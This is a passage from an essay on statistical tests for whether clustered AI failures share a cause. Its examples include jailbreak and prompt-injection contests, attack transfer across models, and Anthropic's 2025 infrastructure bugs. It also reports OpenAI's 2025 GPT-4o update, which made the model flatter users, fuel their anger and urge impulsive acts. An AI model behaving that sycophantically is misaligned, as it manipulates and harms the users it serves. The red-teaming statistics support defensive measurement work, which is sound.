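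That record should also leave out people who weren't really searching. The query count in the work on the later safeguards included only users who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused by the safeguards, because others might have joined the programme for different reasons.

For very large contests, a test based on calendar time would be useless. The 62,000 successes in the spring of 2025 came 42 seconds apart on average. With that many gaps, the 5 percent threshold for CV² is about 1.01, so the ordinary difference between busy and quiet hours would be enough to push CV² above it.

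### Whether every attempt is equally likely to succeed

The best evidence for measuring time by effort comes from Dziemian and colleagues. They plotted successes against attempts for each of 13 models and got roughly straight lines, so the chance of success per attempt stayed about the same as the contest went on. But a roughly straight line can still contain short bursts, and several of the lines bent upwards somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective attack and were reusing it.

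The largest group of nearly identical attacks they found had 63 members, all from one participant. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A log of successes would contain 63 events, many probably close together even when their spacing is measured in attempts. Someone interested in discoveries should count the whole group as one, as with duplicate tickets.

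Another line went flat for a while because the model's service was having problems. People kept trying, but many of their attempts presumably could not have succeeded. A flat stretch like this creates a long gap that has nothing to do with how strong the safeguards are.

Searchers also improve with practice. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring 2025 contest late, after many participants had spent weeks attacking other models, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate against it. An hour of search late in a contest may therefore yield as many successes as several early hours, and if all hours are counted equally, successes will bunch towards the end.

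The subject of the search can matter even more. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker reports that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Searchers who switched from the first subject to the second could succeed about thirty times as often with the same effort. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's protections against cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A record that mixes models and subjects needs a separate rate for each.

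Machines now do much of the searching for jailbreaks, which makes total effort harder to add up. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and planned to continue them after release. Nobody knows how many hours of skilled human work that equals. Cost might serve as a common unit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares models by how much money an attacker would have to spend to break them. FAR.AI tested four models in July 2026. It broke two for under $300 each and did not break the other two.

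### Evidence from software flaws

Security researchers have studied the timing of discoveries in ordinary software for much longer. They use the term "rediscovery" when someone independently finds a flaw that another person has already found. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery* cites a study of Google's Chrome browser in which more than one party had found 15 of 668 flaws, or 2.25 percent. In a private stockpile of secret flaws, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7 percent after a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives higher rates of 12.7 percent overall, 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for the Android operating system.

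These percentages are large enough to affect Greenwood's test if a log lists every report. If the original finds are random and each repeat arrives almost immediately, the rule for duplicate entries implies that Chrome's rate would raise the average CV² to about 1.22 and Android's to about 1.44. The threshold for 100 gaps is 1.327, so the Android log would usually look clustered even though each flaw had a separate origin.

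Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of repeat reports for Chrome and Android came in the first month after the original disclosure. If the reports were spread evenly over a year, about 8 percent would come in the first month. Part of the difference may be because people stop reporting a flaw once the company has patched it. Searchers may also have been following the same lead.

Steinberg's *Why Do Multiple CyberSecurity Researchers Suddenly Discover The Same Vulnerabilities* describes four teams that independently found similar flaws at about the same time, after twenty years in which nobody had noticed them. He quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who argued that whatever led one person to a long-dormant flaw "will make someone else discover it too". A cluster of discoveries can therefore have a shared cause in how people search, such as a new tool or idea, even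 if nobody copied anyone else.

Gaps might also lengthen as people use up the easy flaws. *Software Security Economics* found no evidence that the rate of fixes fell in three software systems, although the time between fixes tended, very roughly, to increase. The straight lines in the prompt-injection contest suggest that searchers weren't running out of attacks there either, but the contest lasted only three weeks.

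People probably search for jailbreaks much as they search for software flaws. In both fields they follow prizes, new releases and one another's publications, so discoveries can cluster for the same reasons. Rediscovery rates for software flaws are harder to apply to jailbreaks. A software flaw usually sits in a particular piece of code, so engineers can tell whether two reports describe the same one, but there is no agreed way to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. Jailbreaks also don't always work again. Many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same models.

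Most of the software flaws in the three systems needed only one fix. With GPT-5.6, however, UK testers found universal jailbreaks in every round before launch and expected more searching to turn up similar ones after OpenAI's fixes, according to the security company Penligent. Testers may therefore find similar jailbreaks after one is patched, so runs of related finds may be more likely than in the software data.

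A jailbreak can also work on several companies' models, whereas a flaw in Chrome's own code doesn't affect a browser built on different code. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their contest, and tried them on the others. Between 44 and 81 percent worked, depending on the model. If people try a new jailbreak on every major model the day it is found, several companies will each record a discovery that day, all from one person's find.

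## When clustering supports a common cause

A significant value of G is evidence against a constant-rate Poisson process. A shared fault can produce such a value, but so can changes in use, contagion, recording practices and chance. A company needs evidence besides the failure dates to choose between these explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Shared fault | The failures stop when engineers reverse one change |
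| Changed exposure | The clustering disappears when the gaps count requests or hours of search |
| Contagion | Later entries are retries of a failed request or mention an earlier report |
| Recording practice | The dates of entry cluster, but the dates of occurrence don't |
| Chance | Investigators find no link, and later windows show no clustering |

The evidence for chance is the weakest, because later windows would also look unremarkable if a fault had caused the cluster and then disappeared. Several explanations can be true at once. For example, a faulty release might cause a few failures, users might retry each one, and the publicity might lead journalists to older cases.

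### How often a positive result means a shared fault

As an invented example, suppose a company has tested 1,000 windows, and 10 percent of them contain a shared fault. Greenwood's test detects 60 percent of those faults. It misses the rest, including any that were present throughout the window and so did not make the gaps between failures more uneven. The test also gives a positive result in 30 percent of the other windows, because of exposure, contagion, recording practice or chance.

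| Hypothetical windows | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a shared fault | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Without one | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| All windows | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Only 60 of the 330 positive results come from windows with a shared fault, so a positive result raises the probability of a shared fault from the company's initial 10 percent to about 18 percent. A negative result lowers it to 6 percent.

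A stricter significance level wouldn't help much. At the 5 percent level, chance accounts for at most 45 of the 270 false alarms. Even if the company removed all 45 without missing any more faults, the probability would rise only to 21 percent. The other false alarms come from records that really do cluster, but for some other reason.

Merging duplicates and measuring the gaps between failures by number of requests would remove other reasons for clustering, which helps more than making the test more sensitive. If these steps halved the false alarms, the probability of a shared fault would rise to 31 percent. A test that detected every shared fault but still gave 270 false alarms would raise it only to 27 percent.

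The probability of a shared fault after a positive result also depends on the starting probability. If 30 percent of the windows that follow a major release contain a shared fault, 46 percent of those that test positive will contain one. A company could estimate all three inputs from past windows in which engineers have diagnosed the failures.

### Contagion and unequal risk

Greenwood and Yule (1920) similarly asked whether chance could explain why some factory workers had repeated accidents, in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*. In one shop that made high-explosive shells, 584 workers had 253 accidents between them.

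| Accidents per worker | None | One | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 397 | 133 | 47 | 5 | 2 |
| Expected if all had the same constant risk | 379 | 163 | 36 | 5 | 1 |
| Expected if one accident made another more likely | 403 | 125 | 44 | 10 | 2 |

Too many workers had no accidents, and too many had two or more, for everyone to have had the same constant risk. The formula in the last row fits much better, but Greenwood and Yule refused to treat this as evidence that one accident led to another. Their formula implied, absurdly, that each worker's accident made everyone else safer, and the workers might also have had different risks from the start. Greenwood and Yule thought that in reality, earlier accidents and differences in initial risk would usually both play a part.

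In 1943 the mathematician William Feller drew the same distinction between true contagion, in which one event makes another more likely, and apparent contagion, which comes from differences in risk. The two can produce exactly the same counts. Suppose a company sells its model to many customers and counts each customer's failures over one week.

- With unequal risk, each customer has a constant failure rate. The rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of one failure a week.
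- With contagion, every customer starts with a rate of 0.693 failures a week, and each failure adds another 0.693 to that customer's rate.

In the first case, the probability that a customer has n failures is the average of the Poisson probability over all the possible rates:

∫ e^(−λ) × (e^(−λ) λⁿ/n!) dλ = 1/2^(n+1).

Half of the customers have no failures, a quarter have one, an eighth have two, and so on. With contagion, the chance of no failures is e^(−0.693), also a half, and the other probabilities match too. Both distributions are negative binomial. Long derives the negative binomial from apparent contagion in *Derivation of the negative binomial distribution from the compound Poisson process*.

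The dates of failures can sometimes distinguish contagion from fixed differences between customers. If each customer's rate is constant, half of the failures should fall in the first half of the week. With contagion, the rate rises as failures accumulate, so only 41 percent do. Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, prove that if people differ in risk but their accidents are otherwise independent, each person's total divides between two equal periods as if a fair coin toss placed each accident, however the risk varies from person to person. But growing use would also move failures into the second half, so the company would have to correct for it first.

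In some cases even a complete list of dates isn't enough. Suppose a customer who has had n failures in t weeks has a current failure rate of

(1 + n)/(1 + t).

With contagion, the customer's current failure rate is (1 + n)/(1 + t) after n failures in t weeks. Each failure raises the rate, and time without failures lowers it, perhaps because the customer gains experience. Every possible list of dates then has exactly the same probability as with unequal risk, because the same formula gives the best estimate of a customer's constant rate. With unequal risk, a failure is evidence that the customer's rate was high all along.

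An experiment could distinguish contagion from unequal risk. If the company suspects that retries cause further failures, it could switch off automatic retries for a randomly chosen half of its customers. Those customers should have fewer later failures than the rest if the clustering comes from contagion, but no fewer if it comes from unequal risk.

The same ambiguity affects a single service's log, with weeks in place of customers. A temporary fault can raise the risk for a whole week, or one failure can set off others during that week, and both can produce the same weekly counts.

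### One release at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

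OpenAI could connect the complaints to the update quickly because it knew exactly when the update had gone out. Before the release, the automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The update was a common cause of the complaints, but it contained several changes, including an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involving memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Restoring the old version removed all the changes, so OpenAI could end the problem before it knew which ones were responsible.

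### Three bugs at Anthropic

Four months later, Claude users complained of worse answers, and this time there were three separate causes. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes these causes, which were behind the single September 2025 status ticket mentioned earlier.

| Bug | Dates in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August, with a fix on 4 September | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 |
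| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| A compiler fault | From 25 or 26 August, with the last fixes by 12 September | The model sometimes failed to consider the most likely next word |

The routing bug at first affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Later messages in the same conversation usually went to the same server, so one user could get a run of bad answers while another got none.

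Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's change. The bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware, which created a "confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause", as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company. Anthropic's head of reliability said the service also had capacity and reliability problems for much of July and August. A log of complaints from that summer could therefore include failures from sources other than the three bugs.

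Anthropic's evaluations weren't sensitive enough to detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic says detailed user reports helped it identify and isolate the bugs. Engineers then fixed each one separately. They couldn't reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, so they reversed the change there as a precaution.

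The compiler fault was also older than the failures it caused. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem, and this workaround happened to hide the fault. Engineers removed the workaround on 26 August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. From the dates of the failures, they could at best have found the change that exposed the fault, not the fault's origin.

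A test might well have detected clustering in the complaints in both cases, but OpenAI could end its problem by reversing one release, while Anthropic needed three fixes. For a company deciding what to repair, failures share a cause if one repair would have prevented them all. By this standard, OpenAI's release was a common cause even though it combined several changes. Anthropic's weak evaluations let all three bugs persist, but better evaluations wouldn't have repaired any of them.

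### Knox's test

Failures that come from one fault will often resemble one another and occur close together. Greenwood's test does not take the type of each failure into account, but a test from epidemiology does.

Knox proposed it in *The Detection of Space‐Time Interactions* (1964), and used it to ask whether children who developed leukaemia at about the same time also tended to live near one another. For AI failures, the kind of failure can take the place of the child's address. The steps below adapt the description by Pemmaraju (2020), in *Knox Space-Time Interaction Test*:

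1. Decide how close in time two failures must be to count as close, and what makes them alike.
2. Count the pairs of failures that are both close and alike.
3. Keep the dates fixed, shuffle the kinds among them at random, and count again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with at least as many pairs as the real record.

Suppose a model fails eight times in 60 days, with four timeouts and four garbled answers. The table gives two invented records with the same failure dates but a different kind of failure on some of them.

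| Day | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Timeout | Garbled |
| 9 | Timeout | Timeout |
| 14 | Garbled | Garbled |
| 15 | Garbled | Timeout |
| 16 | Garbled | Timeout |
| 17 | Garbled | Garbled |
| 23 | Timeout | Timeout |
| 58 | Timeout | Garbled |

Greenwood's test gives the same result for both records. The nine gaps last 4, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 6, 35 and 2 days, so G is 1,334/3,600, or 0.371. CV² is about 2.3, above the 5 percent threshold of about 1.64, so the failures cluster. However, 92 percent of G comes from the 35-day gap.

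For Knox's test, two failures count as close if they are at most three days apart. Only the four failures from day 14 to day 17 are close to any others, and they form six close pairs. All six pairs are alike in record A, but only two are alike in record B, the pair of garbled answers and the pair of timeouts.

With so few failures, we can list every possible shuffle. There are 70 ways to choose which four dates have the garbled answers:

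- In 36 of them, the four close dates have two failures of each kind, which gives two matching pairs.
- In 32, they have three of one kind and one of the other, which gives three.
- In the other two, all four are the same kind, which gives six.

The p-value for record A is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03. For record B it is 1, because every shuffle gives at least two matching pairs. The failures in record A look as if they were caused by a temporary fault that garbles answers, while record B looks more like a few days when all kinds of failure became more common.

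A rise in the failure rate that affects all kinds equally doesn't trigger Knox's test. If a product launch triples both timeouts and garbled answers, the busy days contain more failures, but each failure is as likely to be a timeout as before. Given the dates, every arrangement of the kinds is equally likely, as the shuffling assumes. The test therefore allows for growing use without request counts, as long as that growth raises the rate of every kind of failure in the same proportion.

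Very small records can't give a significant result. With six failures, three of each kind, there are only 20 arrangements. Swapping the two kinds never changes the count, so at least two of the 20 tie for the highest count, and the p-value can't fall below 0.10.

Knox's test could still help the company find shared faults. Of the 330 windows in which Greenwood's test was positive, 60, or 18 percent, contain a shared fault. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company applies Knox's test to all 330 windows, and it detects half of the 60 shared faults and gives a false alarm in a tenth of the other 270 windows. It would then be positive in 57 windows, and 30 of them, or 53 percent, would contain a shared fault.

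### Choosing the kinds

The company has to define the kinds of failure before it looks at the dates, and ideally whoever sorts the failures shouldn't know when they happened. Otherwise an engineer who suspects a fault might give every failure in a week with many failures the same label.

Failures with different symptoms can share a cause. In the spring of 2026, after the bug that made Claude Code discard its own reasoning, some users complained that it was forgetful and others that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes that the bug caused both problems, because discarding the reasoning also made it harder to reuse stored text. Sorting these complaints by symptom would have split one bug's failures between two kinds. Sorting by model can instead combine failures with different causes. In the summer of 2025, it would have put failures from all three bugs under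 Sonnet 4.

Testing for clustering can work well when the reports share a narrow symptom. Reports of Thai or Chinese characters in English answers could have come only from a period of about nine days, while the routing bug lasted a month. Knox's test might therefore have helped Anthropic separate the bug that caused them, one of three, from the general decline.

In *Space–time clustering of childhood high hyperdiploid B-cell precursor acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, Bychkov, Engsner and colleagues (2026) applied a modern version of Knox's test to Swedish children with leukaemia and found clustering only after separating the cases by type. They found no clustering by place and date of birth among all 1,446 cases of the most common form (p = 0.87), but found it among the 466 with one genetic subtype (p = 0.005). They ran eight such tests, on four groups of patients, each by birth and by diagnosis.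 The subtype's result by birth just survives a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, but its result by diagnosis (p = 0.011) does not.

### What still triggers Knox's test

Knox's test gives false alarms when exposure changes more for one kind of failure than for another. *Adjusting for population shifts and covariates in space–time interaction tests* (Schmertmann, 2015) explains the equivalent problem in epidemiology, where people move between areas during the study. Suppose programming failures make up 20 percent of a log in the first half of the year and 80 percent in the second, because a new coding product has attracted programmers. Two failures from the same half are alike 68 percent of the time, since 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. If each half has the same number of failures, two chosen at random from the whole year are alike only about 50 percent of the time. Failures close together in time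 therefore match more often than they would if their dates were shuffled, even if no fault exists.

Schmertmann's solution is to make some shuffles more likely than others, according to how exposure changed. The company would then need to know how much each kind of use grew, so Knox's test would no longer have the advantage of working without request counts.

The test also gives a positive result when one failure causes others of the same kind. Smith, Pike and colleagues (1976), in *Epidemiology of childhood leukaemia in Greater London*, point out that Knox's test would detect both a virus that passes from child to child and something in the environment that acts in one place for a limited time. Similarly, timeouts that lead to retries and further timeouts can look just like timeouts that a temporary fault causes separately. Duplicate entries are a worse problem, because two records of one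 failure are always alike and nearly always close in time.

Trying several definitions of "close" also risks a false positive. Smith and colleagues tried 12 time limits and 12 distances on the births of 172 children who later died of leukaemia. Four of the 144 combinations were statistically significant before correction, fewer than the seven or so expected by chance, and none would have remained significant after correcting for the number of combinations. A company that tries several time limits can account for this by simulating the whole search, as it would for several windows.

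A negative result doesn't rule out a shared cause either. Smith and colleagues give the example of a common virus that causes leukaemia in so few of the children it infects that the cases would be too scattered to form close pairs. A clustering test could also miss a software fault that affects many requests but rarely causes a visible failure.

Long delays between cause and effect can also hide a link. Smith and colleagues extended Knox's test by giving each patient a period in which they could have caught the disease and another in which they could have passed it on. In their example with five invented patients, four transmissions are possible based on timing and four based on place, but only two are possible based on both. A company could adapt this by checking which versions of its software handled each failed request, instead of whether the failures happened on nearby days.

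### Common-cause failure in engineering

Safety engineers faced the problem of shared causes long before AI companies did. A nuclear plant may have two pumps so that one can take over if the other fails, but the second pump is useless if the same fault disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, usually defined as the failure of two or more components, at the same time or within a short interval, as a direct result of a shared cause.

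The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the mid-1970s, is the simplest way to calculate the effect. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures have a shared cause that disables all the components together, and that the rest are independent. If each of two components fails with probability Q, the chance that both fail is about

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

Suppose a company uses a backup model for requests that its main model can't answer, and each model is unavailable 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable 0.01 percent of the time. If β is 10 percent, the probability that both are unavailable is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 0.11 percent, eleven times as high.

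A second backup hardly helps when β is 10 percent. It would make a complete outage a hundred times rarer if failures were independent, but here it lowers the chance only from 0.108 percent to 0.100 percent, because the shared cause disables the second backup too. The model overstates this effect, since a real fault may disable two of three components and spare the third. More detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, allow for this.

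Estimating β requires deciding which failures had a shared cause, and timing alone can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the main model and its backup each fail 100 times a year, at random and independently, so β is zero. About 2 percent of the main model's failures will come within an hour of a backup failure by chance, and about 42 percent will come within a day of one. A company that counted every such coincidence as a common-cause failure would estimate β at 2 percent if it used the one-hour interval and 42 percent if it used the one-day interval.

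Engineers therefore examine the failed parts and the maintenance records as well as the dates of the failures, and judge how strong the evidence for a shared cause is. An AI company can do the equivalent by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the failures stop. Anthropic found the last of its 2026 faults this way, by removing individual lines from Claude Code's standing instructions and rerunning a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the instruction to be brief had lowered performance by 3 percent, and the company removed it.

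The engineering definition also leaves out some failures that an AI company would want to connect. Suppose the same bug disables the main model in March and the backup in September. The other model still works each time, so a safety engineer may not count the two as a common-cause failure. But fixing the bug before the March failure would have prevented both.
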